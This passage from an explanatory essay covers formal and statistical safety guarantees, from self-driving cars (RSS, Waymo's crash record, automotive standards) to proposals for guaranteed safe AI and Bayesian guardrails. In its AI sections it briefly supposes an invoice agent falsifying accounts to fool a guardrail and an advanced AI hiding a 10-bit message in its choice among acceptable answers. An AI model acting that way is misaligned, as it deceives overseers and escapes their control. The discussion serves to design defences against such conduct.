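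IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model has to make about other road users in common situations, such as their top speed, hardest braking and response time. Developers must base these on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which includes more than what drivers usually do but not everything physically possible. The standard doesn't give numbers. To choose a braking limit, a developer would want to know how often real drivers brake harder than, say, 8 m/s², so the worst-case proof depends on a statistical judgement about which behaviour is rare enough to exclude.

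RSS relies on similar assumptions about what the car can't see. At 30 metres per second, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, so it would have to stay that far back to avoid hitting a stationary car hidden by the one in front. Many drivers leave much less room. RSS allows a shorter gap by assuming that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, the car behind may hit the stopped car without having broken any rule.

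The guarantee also doesn't cover some collisions with pedestrians. A car with a green light may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible. The guarantee therefore limits what the car can be blamed for, which isn't the same as limiting how many people get hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules, but drunk drivers and running children won't follow them.

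### What the proof leaves out

Critics have found other gaps. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules as equations of motion and not in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what the rules jointly imply. It proposes a logic of obligations and permissions to fix this. The safety researcher Philip Koopman and two colleagues pointed out in 2019 that braking depends on slopes, bends and the road surface, all of which can change while a car brakes. In the example, if the rear car reaches a wet patch where it can brake at only 4 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road, the safe distance doubles to 79 metres.

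A car that always allowed for a wet patch would drive very conservatively. Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing driving into narrower sets of conditions, each with its own values, but the car must then recognise which set applies. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later attempts to calibrate the model with recorded driving and to allow for uncertain perception.

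Perception is the largest gap, because the formula is useless if the car doesn't notice the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues switch to probabilities here and aim for less than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. They propose three independent sensing systems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability of at most *p* per hour of missing a danger, and any two miss one together at most *c* times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The probability that the majority misses it is then at most

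3*cp*².

False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If each system also raises a false alarm with probability at most *p*, the combined bound for both types of error is 6*cp*².

If *c* is 1, each system may make each type of error once in about 77,000 hours. By the rule of three, about 230,000 error-free hours of testing would be enough for each system, compared with three billion hours for the whole car. But if *c* were 10,000, the same three systems together could make a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours.

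The researchers argue that *c* should be small because different sensors fail in different ways. In fog, a camera may miss a real object while lidar detects one that isn't there. This is plausible, but checking it directly would take more testing than the method was meant to save, as with Butler and Finelli's voting programs.

### How many miles would be enough?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to proofs because they considered it impractical to demonstrate safety by driving. They estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and expect society to demand that machines be 1,000 times safer, which means about one fatal accident in a billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and 95% confidence would require three times as many. The developer would then have to repeat the driving after changing even one line of the planning software.

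They also doubt that simulated miles can replace real ones. A simulator may accurately predict how people react to one version of the software, but if a new version behaves oddly and confuses other drivers, the simulator may not model their reaction. Driving on empty roads also provides little evidence of safety.

A target 1,000 times stricter than human driving is debatable, though, since a car only twice as safe as a human driver would already save many lives. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated what it would take to show that self-driving cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

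| | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 |
| Miles without a single case needed to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

All figures are for 95% confidence. The last row gives the distance at which a car that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show before release that their cars caused few enough deaths, and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators could adapt as evidence came in.

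### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since come close to the smaller figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

Waymo built the human comparison in three steps:

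1. It divided the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove in the same counties. It left out freeways, because it had driven few miles on them.
2. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
3. It increased the number of injury crashes to allow for those that drivers never report to the police, which a government study put at 32%.

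Without the third step, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame but makes the record hard to compare with the guarantee in RSS. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. RSS wouldn't prevent many of those, because a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead can still be hit from behind.

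The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. The miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software, and the latest could be better or worse than the average.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. The study covered four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in the fourth, Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin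 show 84% fewer crashes with injuries. Both results may be right, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, and its data ended 18 months earlier.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the US average rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. One death would raise the upper limit on its rate to 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. The national average is also a rough standard for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

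Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers may not take billions of miles, however. Kalra and Paddock's largest figures are for cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. If the death rate for Waymo's cars is 80% lower than for human drivers, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. That is about twice the distance they had driven by June.

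For now, the best evidence on deaths is the number of crashes causing "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes, or about 3 instead of 58. With only three cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance. This makes a reduction in deaths likely, but a type of crash that is rare and usually fatal would hardly affect the figure. The 271 million miles driven are also too few to show that a car is 1,000 times safer than a human driver.

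### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had already had to halt freeway rides in California once that year. After the ban, it stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where it had been using them, including Phoenix and Miami.

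The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have counted as injury crashes anyway. Injury crash statistics don't distinguish between an empty closed lane and a near miss with workers.

Even if the figure had included freeways and people had been hurt, the average might barely have changed. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and a driverless car has injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. Its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Someone choosing a taxi could still rely on that average, but a road worker could not use it to judge their own risk.

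The incidents also show why a proof about following distances isn't enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include traffic cones, temporary signs and police activity in the information a car's sensing system must provide. A car that misreads the cones could keep a safe distance from every other vehicle while driving into the closure.

A developer could get a statistical bound for this one situation. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 by mistake, the car would have to pass 3,000 varied and realistic closures without an error. This is much easier than driving another 271 million miles, but somebody first has to realise that closures need their own test. The DMV took a worst-case approach by banning all freeway driving. The ban prevents this hazard on freeways without an estimate of its probability, but passengers also lose the freeway trips that would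 have been safe.

### What the standards ask for

The main car standards cover different causes of harm, and ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems. It assigns each hazard a level from A to D based on how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could regain control. At level D, random hardware faults may violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. The limit is once in 10 million hours for levels B and C, and level A has no limit. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, the level D limit works out to three violations of that goal a year across the fleet.

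As in aviation, ISO 26262 requires software to follow a development process rather than meet a target failure rate. But a car can meet the standard and still drive badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car can crash because of a bad decision even when every component works perfectly.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, for instance when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise an unusual arrangement of cones. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, by criteria they choose themselves. The construction closures show how hard the search is, because even a familiar hazard like a road closure can take endless forms.

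UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many hazards and types of evidence the developer must consider, and requires an independent assessment and monitoring after release. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a vehicle can't pass by driving a certain number of miles. A proof about following distances, a hardware failure rate and a set of tests on road closures could each support a different part of the case.

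International rules are moving in the same direction. The existing UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and forbids them to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring on the road.

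### Waymo's safety case

Waymo keeps its crash statistics separate from its decision that a car is safe enough to release. The main claim in its safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria and checks each new version of its software against those criteria. The evidence covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. Waymo describes this evidence as tests and metrics, not as proofs. A separate review examines whether the process is sound.

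Simulation provides some of the evidence about deaths that miles driven can't. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulator may not predict how people react to new software. This is less of a concern here because the crashes really happened, but the result still depends on how the other driver would have responded to a car that behaved differently.

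After release, the crash record checks the approval process. If versions that met the criteria have done well on the road, Waymo can argue that the criteria are good and that the next version will do well too. This helps answer the objection that every software change resets the count of miles, because the miles are now evidence for the approval method as well as for a single version. Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of argument from past products useful but limited, and it is weaker when the next product does something new.

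Waymo had to stop its new freeway driving in California twice in one year. Waymo says it checks every version of its software before release, so this process presumably approved the software that drove into the construction zones. That is a reason to trust the process less for new kinds of road, though the evidence that it works for city streets is still strong.

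## Can a formal guarantee cover what an advanced AI system does in the world?

The proof behind RSS covers only a few driving situations, and even there it relies on someone's assumption about how hard other cars can brake. An advanced AI system might write software, design molecules or negotiate with people, so a proof about its effects would need assumptions about much more of the world. Some researchers believe that such guarantees are feasible and that the most capable systems shouldn't run without them. Others doubt that proofs will ever cover much beyond the software itself.

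### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which checks whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

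For example, an AI system might screen orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would rule out sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the verifier would check that the risk from each order stays below a set limit. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. The design resembles a shield in this respect, but its model of the environment is much more ambitious.

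Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels in different columns aren't equivalent.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | Standard tests |
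| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
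| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

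Under the proposal, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier might prove that failure is impossible in the world model, or that its probability is at most one in a million, so the proposal allows both worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. The world model can also mix the two. For example, it can give probabilities for equipment failures but only a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to check every behaviour in the set.

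The invoice agent's two hazards differ greatly on these scales. A guarantee against Hazard A, a payment to an unapproved account, needs only a short hand-written specification and no model of suppliers or criminals. A guarantee against Hazard B, a payment of the wrong amount, would need a world model that nobody has.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI tested one version of ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but the theory has produced a low failure rate rather than a proof that no bridge will fall.

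### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Under their plan, every powerful program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and computer chips would run only programs with a valid proof. Similar checks would control drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories.

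They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A neural network would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn what it learned into code that is easier to verify. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success with a network that had learned to add. Software extracted the method as Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. However, addition has an exact specification, unlike a task such as recognising a forged invoice.

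Tegmark and Omohundro support their claim with a theorem of Gödel's. They infer from it that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AI might find. The inference is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, because checking every state would in principle produce either a violation or a proof. But a machine with 40 bytes of memory has about 10⁹⁶ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof may exist that nobody can find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. The state-checking argument also doesn't apply to a drone flying over a crowd, because nobody has a complete description of that system.

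The two proposals are closer than this suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and their own list of research problems includes proving bounds on probabilities. In the talk, Tegmark says AGI should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compares this to the rules for selling medicines.

### Bounding harm without knowing the true world model

A developer who doesn't know which world model is right could use many at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. The committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but relying on it lets one member with an absurd theory block everything. The paper therefore uses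 the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible given the data.

Each theory *i* starts with a prior probability *P*(*i*). After the system observes data *D*, Bayes' rule gives the theory a posterior probability proportional to

*P*(*i*) × *P*(*D* | *i*).

The method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main result is that if

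α < δ × *P*(true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every possible action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

A guardrail can then block any action for which the right-hand side is above a chosen limit.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a request to pay a supplier at a new account, and the company has three theories about what is going on.

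| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that paying causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has changed banks | 90% | 1% |
| A criminal may have access to the supplier's email | 9.9% | 60% |
| A criminal has taken over the supplier's email | 0.1% | 100% |

The average risk is about 7%. With α = 5%, the method keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 60%. With α = 0.04%, it keeps all three and the bound is 100%. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the company wanted 95% confidence in the bound, α would have to be below 0.05%, so the company would need the 0.04% setting.

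The proof depends on how the true theory's posterior changes over time. Misleading data can lower the posterior, but its reciprocal can't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of the prior. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, the method keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

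This result doesn't require the data points to be independent. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and no two theories are identical, the guardrail can eventually use a simpler rule based only on the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If every theory leaves out credit notes, no choice of α will correct the omission. To choose α, the company also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior, although it doesn't know which theory is true. While the accounts are accurate, data can't distinguish the theory that a payment caused harm from the theory that the accounts recorded it as harmful. An agent that learned to falsify the accounts could exploit the difference. With a small enough α,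 the method would probably keep both theories until the first falsification, so it could treat falsifying the accounts as a harm to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game. An agent had up to 25 turns, and on each turn it chose one of ten slot machines, whose average payouts depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values. This gave 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous.

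Across 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned very little. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as averaging the theories. For the theorem to give 95% confidence in this game, α would have to be below 0.005%, which is at the cautious end of the range.

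As with δ-shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 turns would be 93%. The researchers list several other open problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to calculate the posteriors for realistic theories. A neural network could estimate the posteriors, but then the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

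### Does a proof about a model apply to the world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof applies only to a mathematical model. For instance, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but had no proof that the lander would touch down safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. The critics expect proofs about AI systems to have the same limits.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model includes every behaviour the real system can produce, and perhaps others, then a proof that no behaviour in the model is harmful also applies to the real system. A shield's abstraction has to meet the same condition. Ammann would also monitor the system in use and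 switch to a more cautious controller if the data stopped matching the model.

This answers the claim that the model must be perfect. But showing that the model leaves nothing out still requires evidence about the world, and the wider the model, the more safe behaviour the verifier will block. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three imaginary springs. The robot could beat most people, which is evidence that simple models can be useful. But the simulation had no proven limit on its error, so the example doesn't show that such models can support guarantees.

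Doubt about the model can be part of the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a plan is provably safe according to the model for *n* steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a guarantee allows a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Critics expect guarantees to cover only short periods for reasons like this. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler backup controller is always ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. This could work for a power grid, but a backup controller can't undo the effect of a message that has already persuaded someone.

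### Can anyone specify deception?

Another objection is that nobody can define the most worrying harms precisely. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context, so a rule against false images wouldn't stop all deception. Whether a message misleads people also depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that to prove a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a very detailed model of what happens after people follow the advice. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

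Ammann replies that a specification can rule out certain dangerous states without describing everything people value, and that AI tools can help people find gaps in it. Anyone can inspect a written specification, whereas the effect of training a model on a list of principles is much harder to check. But Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, since most of today's AI agents communicate in natural language.

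An advanced AI could also try to influence people through its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 payment schedules were equally good, the AI could hide a 10-bit message in each choice. Ammann suggests asking only for answers that are provably correct and unique. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such a restriction, and how anyone could build a model of human psychology that safely covers every possible reaction. Listing the buttons a person might press is fairly easy, but if the model allows people to believe anything, almost every message would count as unsafe.

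### Can anyone get enough detail?

Critics also doubt that anyone can collect the data such models need. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a virus can affect a human body for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting the effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

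Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need such a simulation. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells.

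The proposal makes the problem much smaller, but it leaves out other ways DNA can cause harm. A sequence might code for a poison, or someone might insert it directly into human cells. Ammann says the full plan, which also involves preparing antibodies against possible threats, is too hard for current technology.

Even with a good model, a customer would need to know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Critics point out that it could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but accepts that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. The customer would still have to trust the manufacturer or inspect the machine.

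### AI can now write the proofs

Critics expected AI to help with proving, but much less with modelling and specification. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. When Ammann replied to the critics, language models trained with feedback from proof-checking software had raised their success rate on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving, from 26% to 63% in a year.

Similar progress has reached ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code that computers run. They total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody has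 to read them, because a small program can check each step. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one such checker with 300 lines of code.

People have to read the specification because a proof checker can't verify that it matches what they intended. Suppose a specification takes 10 days to write and the proof takes 90. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the total falls from 100 days to 11, 10 of which go to writing the specification.

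Much of the recent progress involves claims that are easy to state. For a mathematical theorem, the statement usually exists before anyone starts on the proof. A rule such as "never read outside the memory set aside for this purpose" can apply to every program. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how the company Harmonic used its AI agent to prove that a faster version of some arithmetic code was equivalent to the original. The old code served as the specification, which works well as long as the old code is correct, but the invoice agent has no perfect older version to match.

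AI can help with specifications too, for example by finding cases that a draft omits. But if an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI assisting them.

### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks directly. Guy Katz's tool did this for the small networks that replaced the ACAS X table. For larger networks, researchers usually prove robustness near a particular input or a limit on how quickly the output can change.

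Such a limit has the form

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*),

where *f* is one of the network's scores and *L* is its Lipschitz constant. If the right answer leads every other by a margin *m*, a change of size *r* can lower its score by at most *Lr* and raise another by at most *Lr*. The answer therefore can't change if

*r* < *m* / (2*L*).

With a lead of 1 and *L* = 5, no change smaller than 0.1 can alter the answer.

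According to the overview *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, such proofs work on networks of up to about a million neurons, and reach that size only in specialised cases. This is a rough figure from a secondary source, but the models behind today's AI agents are much larger. One obstacle is the number of cases a verifier may have to consider. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off, so if the verifier can't tell the state of 300 neurons in advance, there may be 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

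Apart from the problem of size, a robustness certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is right. A network that reliably accepts a certain kind of forged invoice could have a certificate for every one of them. Even a far more powerful verifier would need a definition of good judgement before it could prove that a model has it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. It identifies more immediate uses for formal verification in AI-written code and in the software that surrounds and contains AI systems.

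### Learning a world model that a computer can check

Some researchers hope that AI systems will learn their own world models in a form that a verifier can use. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, outlines how this might work for a robot delivering packages in a warehouse:

1. A language model turns instructions and observations into a precise specification and a small program that describes the warehouse.
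2. A verifier checks the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
3. The language model corrects the program, and the robot uses it to plan.
4. The robot collects new observations, and the process starts again.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods for verifying a system while it learns need an accurate model of the dangers, need complete knowledge of how the environment works, or don't scale to large problems. The robot might also find a shortcut that looks safe only because it has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data, which would protect the workers but keep the robot on familiar routes.

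A model that predicts well on average can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system searching for the best plan tends to favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model estimates the profit from ten equally good plans, and each estimate is independently $100 too high or $100 too low, with equal chances. The average error is zero, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the system will choose an overestimated plan. Measuring accuracy on randomly chosen plans wouldn't reveal this problem.

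### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple used to lead and Ammann now directs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can deliver economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields.

ARIA had planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. It dropped this plan in 2025 because general AI models had improved faster than expected, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. The programme now concentrates on making the tools more powerful and more widely useful. According to a later update, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will develop them into open infrastructure, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

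This seems a sensible choice, because engineers can often state exactly what a program or chip should do. But success with programs and chips would be little evidence for the harder claim that a world model can cover people, economies or living cells well enough to support a guarantee.

### What developers can guarantee now

A guarantee can already cover some of what an AI system does in the world, if every action must pass a check whose rule is simple to state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several early targets of this kind, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

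For the invoice agent, engineers could aim to prove that

- the payment program sends money only to accounts on the approved list;
- the agent has no permission to edit that list;
- total payments never exceed a daily cap;
- the program records every payment before sending it.

These are properties of the code and permissions around the model, so the proofs would still hold if the company replaced the model with a better one or a fraudster took control of it. But they would depend on the hardware, and on the agent having no other way to send money.

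The same approach can't show that the agent reads invoices correctly or gives honest advice, but it can limit the damage if the agent doesn't. With a cap of $20,000 a day and staff who notice any fraud within three days, the company can't pay out more than $60,000 before somebody intervenes, however badly the model behaves. Engineers can prove that the cap holds, but the three days are an assumption about people, which the company could test by staging a few frauds.

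## How can an AI safety case combine proofs, probabilities and test results?

The company's safety case for its invoice agent would contain a proof about the payment program, test results for the AI model and assumptions about the staff. Somebody has to combine these into one conclusion about whether the agent is safe enough. Part of that work is arithmetic, which has to allow for mistakes in all three.

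### When the argument may be wrong

A calculated risk is the true risk only if the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The full risk has two parts:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible mistake then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated figure. A proof that harm is impossible would reduce the 10⁻⁹ to zero but leave the 10⁻⁶ unchanged.

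A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Long arguments are especially prone to error. Physicists once assessed whether RHIC, an American particle collider, could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They used an argument with about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

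Two other researchers found a gap in the argument after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. The corrected risk estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, but the people who switched on the collider couldn't have known that fixing the mistake would reveal no danger.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Software that checks proofs protects mainly against errors in calculation. If the theory behind a safety case has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 98% and the calculation 99%, the whole argument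 has a 96% chance of being sound. Perfecting the calculation would raise this only to 97%.

Doubt about an argument can also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher. Correcting for this doubt matters little for everyday risks such as hazard B, where the agent pays the wrong amount to an approved account. It might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

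The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it created would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes didn't evaporate and could quickly consume the Earth, cosmic rays would have created them in dense stars too, and those stars wouldn't have lasted as long as they have.

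### A tested agent behind a verified gate

Safety engineers often combine a complicated system with a simple backup. For example, the Sizewell B nuclear reactor has two shutdown systems. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a failure rate for the complicated system with a probability of perfection for the simple one.

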